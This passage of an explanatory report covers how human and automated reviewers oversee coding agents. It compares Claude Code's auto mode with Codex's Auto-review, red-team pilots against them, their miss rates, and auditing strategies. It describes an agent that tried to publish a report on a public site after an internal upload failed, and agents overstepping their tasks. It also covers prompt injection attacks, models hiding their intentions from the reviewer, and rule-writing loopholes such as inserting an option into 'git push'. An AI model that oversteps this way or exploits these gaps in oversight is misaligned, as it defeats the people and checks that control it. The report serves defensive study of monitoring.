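With a $20 bonus and a ten-cent penalty, that threshold is about 0.5%. The employer can adjust both amounts to suit the stakes. Most of the bonuses would come from seeded tests, because real dangers are too rare to provide a steady income and someone has to establish which actions were dangerous. That would give reviewers a stronger reason to learn what the tests look like.

Bonuses won't help much if reviewers can lose their jobs for refusing to approve an action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. The second is hard to apply to coding agents because the user who knows what the task requires also wants it finished. An outside reviewer has less reason to approve a bad action but knows less about what the user meant.

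Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who can stop an agent, cancel its access or require it to redo the work, and to treat doing so as part of that person's job. Nobody has measured how much such protection raises catch rates. An employer could start by leaving the time spent on a justified refusal out of a reviewer's handle time, which would have helped the Cigna doctor whose corrections counted against her.

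Refusing should also take less effort. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. A reviewer who can change "delete these twelve branches" to "delete these three" doesn't have to choose between approving a mistake and stopping the work.

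## What should people still review when software reviews first?

In Claude Code, an automated reviewer called auto mode now makes most permission decisions by default. A person sees an action only when a rule requires it or when the reviewer repeatedly blocks the agent's actions.

### How auto mode handles one action

According to Anthropic, one of its own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

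According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks an action like this in a fixed order. It first looks for a permission rule written by the user or their organisation. A matching rule can allow the action, refuse it or require the user's approval. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit most of those in its project folder. A separate model, the classifier, reviews almost everything else.

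The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block and a list of exceptions, then checks whether the user asked for it. The request must be specific, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. Some actions stay blocked even after a direct request, including sending confidential data outside the organisation. A user who wanted to publish the report would have to leave auto mode or publish it by hand.

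When Claude Code itself sends the check, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and removed the contents because they might include hostile instructions. This leaves the classifier without some relevant evidence. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

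A blocked agent gets the reason and usually finds another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier returns no answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

### OpenAI's version, and who has it switched on

Codex has an equivalent called Auto-review. It reviews fewer actions because the agent needs approval only to go outside its sandbox. The table compares the two, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* as the source for Codex.

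| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, project instructions, agent's actions | User's messages, agent's actions and visible messages, results from its tools |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
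| At the limit | Permission prompts return | The agent's turn ends |
| On by default | Yes | No |

Auto-review receives results from the agent's tools. These could show where "abc123" came from, but they can also expose the reviewer to hostile text. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse it again.

Anthropic introduced its reviewer as a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Later versions extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law. In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. OpenAI has been more cautious, keeping the user as the default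 reviewer in Codex. It advises people to start with ordinary approval for most tasks (*权限*, "Permissions").

### What outside testers found

In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic had seen some of those attacks before it made the changes, so part of the improvement could come from fixes for known cases. But on attacks that Apollo had withheld, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the revised version would miss about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

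The 7% miss rate comes from attacks Apollo built to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic warns that it isn't the rate in ordinary use. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent does unprompted. A miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of outright attacks and 40% of well-meant actions that go too far. It will miss about 6% of the dangerous actions in a test set where nine in ten are attacks, and about 36% in a workplace where nine in ten are well-meant. Auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use could easily be higher than 7%. It was higher in March on real actions in which agents had overstepped, and on the ambiguous tasks set by Ji and colleagues.

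Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. The company ran 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the protection came from the agents themselves. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded without one and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

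### The case for letting software go first

In Anthropic's study, auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Software also doesn't get tired, and it is cheap enough to check actions that nobody would pay a person to check.

A software reviewer can also look things up before every decision. When a command would discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. A person could run the same check but would have to remember to do it each time. When testers find a weakness in the software, the vendor can fix it for every user at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's pilot. There is no similar way to make all the people clicking through prompts more attentive.

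Speed matters as well. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Fewer interruptions remove a common reason for switching the checks off, though they don't in themselves make an agent safer. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions altogether. Without an automated reviewer, such users would realistically have none. Meta is taking a similar approach in content moderation.

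### The case against relying on it alone

An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on the model Claude Sonnet 5, so if the agent also runs on Sonnet 5, the same model proposes actions and approves them. When Sonnet 5 isn't available, the classifier usually falls back on whichever model the agent is using. In Codex, the reviewer is another Codex agent.

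OpenAI argues that it helps to separate the reviewer from the main agent, because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and the reviewer is not. That should reduce approvals based on wishful thinking, but it doesn't give the reviewer any new knowledge. If a model mistakes a shared database for a test copy because of the database's name, the same model acting as reviewer may well make the same mistake.

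Published catch rates are weak evidence of whether a reviewer shares the agent's errors, because most come from tests in which researchers planted the dangerous actions. No agent had chosen those actions, so the reviewer could catch them without rejecting a similar model's choice. The March version of auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of the real dangerous actions that agents had chosen. Shared errors could explain the gap, but the real cases may also have been harder.

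Using a different model as the reviewer might help. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, says he has a second model attack an agent's code to find security holes. He doesn't tell the second model that an agent wrote the code.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check, or make a request that seems harmless.

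The vendor also writes the default rules and revises them as it releases new versions, so what an agent may do can change without anyone at the customer's organisation deciding on the change. Vendors want their agents to finish work without interruptions, so they have a reason to make the rules lenient. But Anthropic's list of blocked actions has grown during 2026, and both companies let users read and change the rules. The greater weakness may be that a vendor can't know which of a customer's storage folders holds the only copy of something.

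If auto mode wrongly allows a deletion, nobody has approved it. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, as saying "you're still responsible for what happens". That is sensible for an engineer who chose auto mode and knows its limits, but it is harder to apply to someone who opened Claude Code with its default settings and never saw the command. Such a user could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an action they never approved. An organisation can avoid some of this by naming the person who sets the rules and the person who decides which work may run under them, since people do make those decisions.

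### Setting the rules

By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the code repositories connected to it. Someone at the organisation has to specify which other places are safe and which need extra protection. Anthropic recommends writing this in ordinary sentences, as one would describe the systems to a new engineer.

The rules for blocking and approving actions are easy to get wrong. If an administrator writes a new list of blocked actions without the keyword that keeps the built-in ones, the new list removes the default protection against force-pushes and several other dangers. A developer's personal exception can override some of the organisation's blocks. A rule that requires human approval for commands beginning "git push" won't apply if the agent puts an option between the two words.

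Other choices are matters of policy. The people who will bear the consequences should make these choices, and software can then apply them. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists several that came up in the pilot. One is whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops some harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to step in. Another is what counts as a user's permission in a task that runs for days.

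### Deciding what the software refuses

Few cases reach a person, though the number depends on the design. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, Auto-review refused seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to proceed after four of those refusals, so the user had to deal with only three. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had earlier built a reviewer that approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

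Dangerous actions are much more common among the actions software blocks than among actions in general. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software blocks 83% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones, as auto mode did in March. About one blocked action in six would then be dangerous. This should help human reviewers stay alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But the other five would be false alarms, and someone who keeps seeing them may start to overrule the software by habit.

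The cases left for people are probably harder as well as rarer, because the software has already dealt with the obvious ones, though neither company has published a measurement of this. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems. Some cases will therefore be easy for an engineer who knows, for example, that a storage folder belongs to their own team, but not for a hired reviewer in another company. The work takes more skill than clicking through routine prompts and offers less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants, so it would be a mistake to give it to the cheapest reviewers.

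### Approving what can't be undone

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When Kunsman works on live systems, he turns off auto mode and verifies each step. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks the review before sending it. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. These habits are sensible, but they may not be typical, because Anthropic picked these customers for publicity. Garcia doesn't delegate irreversible actions, or the audits and budgets that his job requires him to sign.

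People can do this kind of review well. In July 2026, a human maintainer refused harmful code that an agent had submitted to an open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

Auto mode's default rules already stop an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. Garcia points out that an agent may be able to create an account that looks like a person's. He thinks organisations may eventually need proof that a human approved something, such as a thumbprint or a physical security key.

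### Auditing what the software allowed

Claude Code lists the actions that auto mode recently refused, which makes false alarms easy to review. The dangerous actions that auto mode missed are among those it allowed, so a reviewer has to go through the session records to find them.

A random sample of allowed actions is unlikely to contain a dangerous one. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the software reviewer misses 17% of those, about one allowed action in 5,900 is dangerous. An auditor who reads 1,000 allowed actions has a 16% chance of finding at least one.

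Auto mode's two-stage check suggests that auditors would do better to sample actions that the quick check flagged and the slower check then cleared. The March miss rates were 6.6% for the quick check alone and 17% for both stages together. This implies that about 60% of the missed actions were in this group, compared with only about 8% of harmless actions. If an auditor drew the 1,000 actions from this group, the chance of including at least one dangerous action would rise to about 72%.

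Anthropic's test set was small, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The audit would also miss anything the quick check failed to flag, which is a reason to keep some of the sample random. An expert would need about 33 hours to review 1,000 actions at two minutes each, and would still have to recognise the dangerous one.
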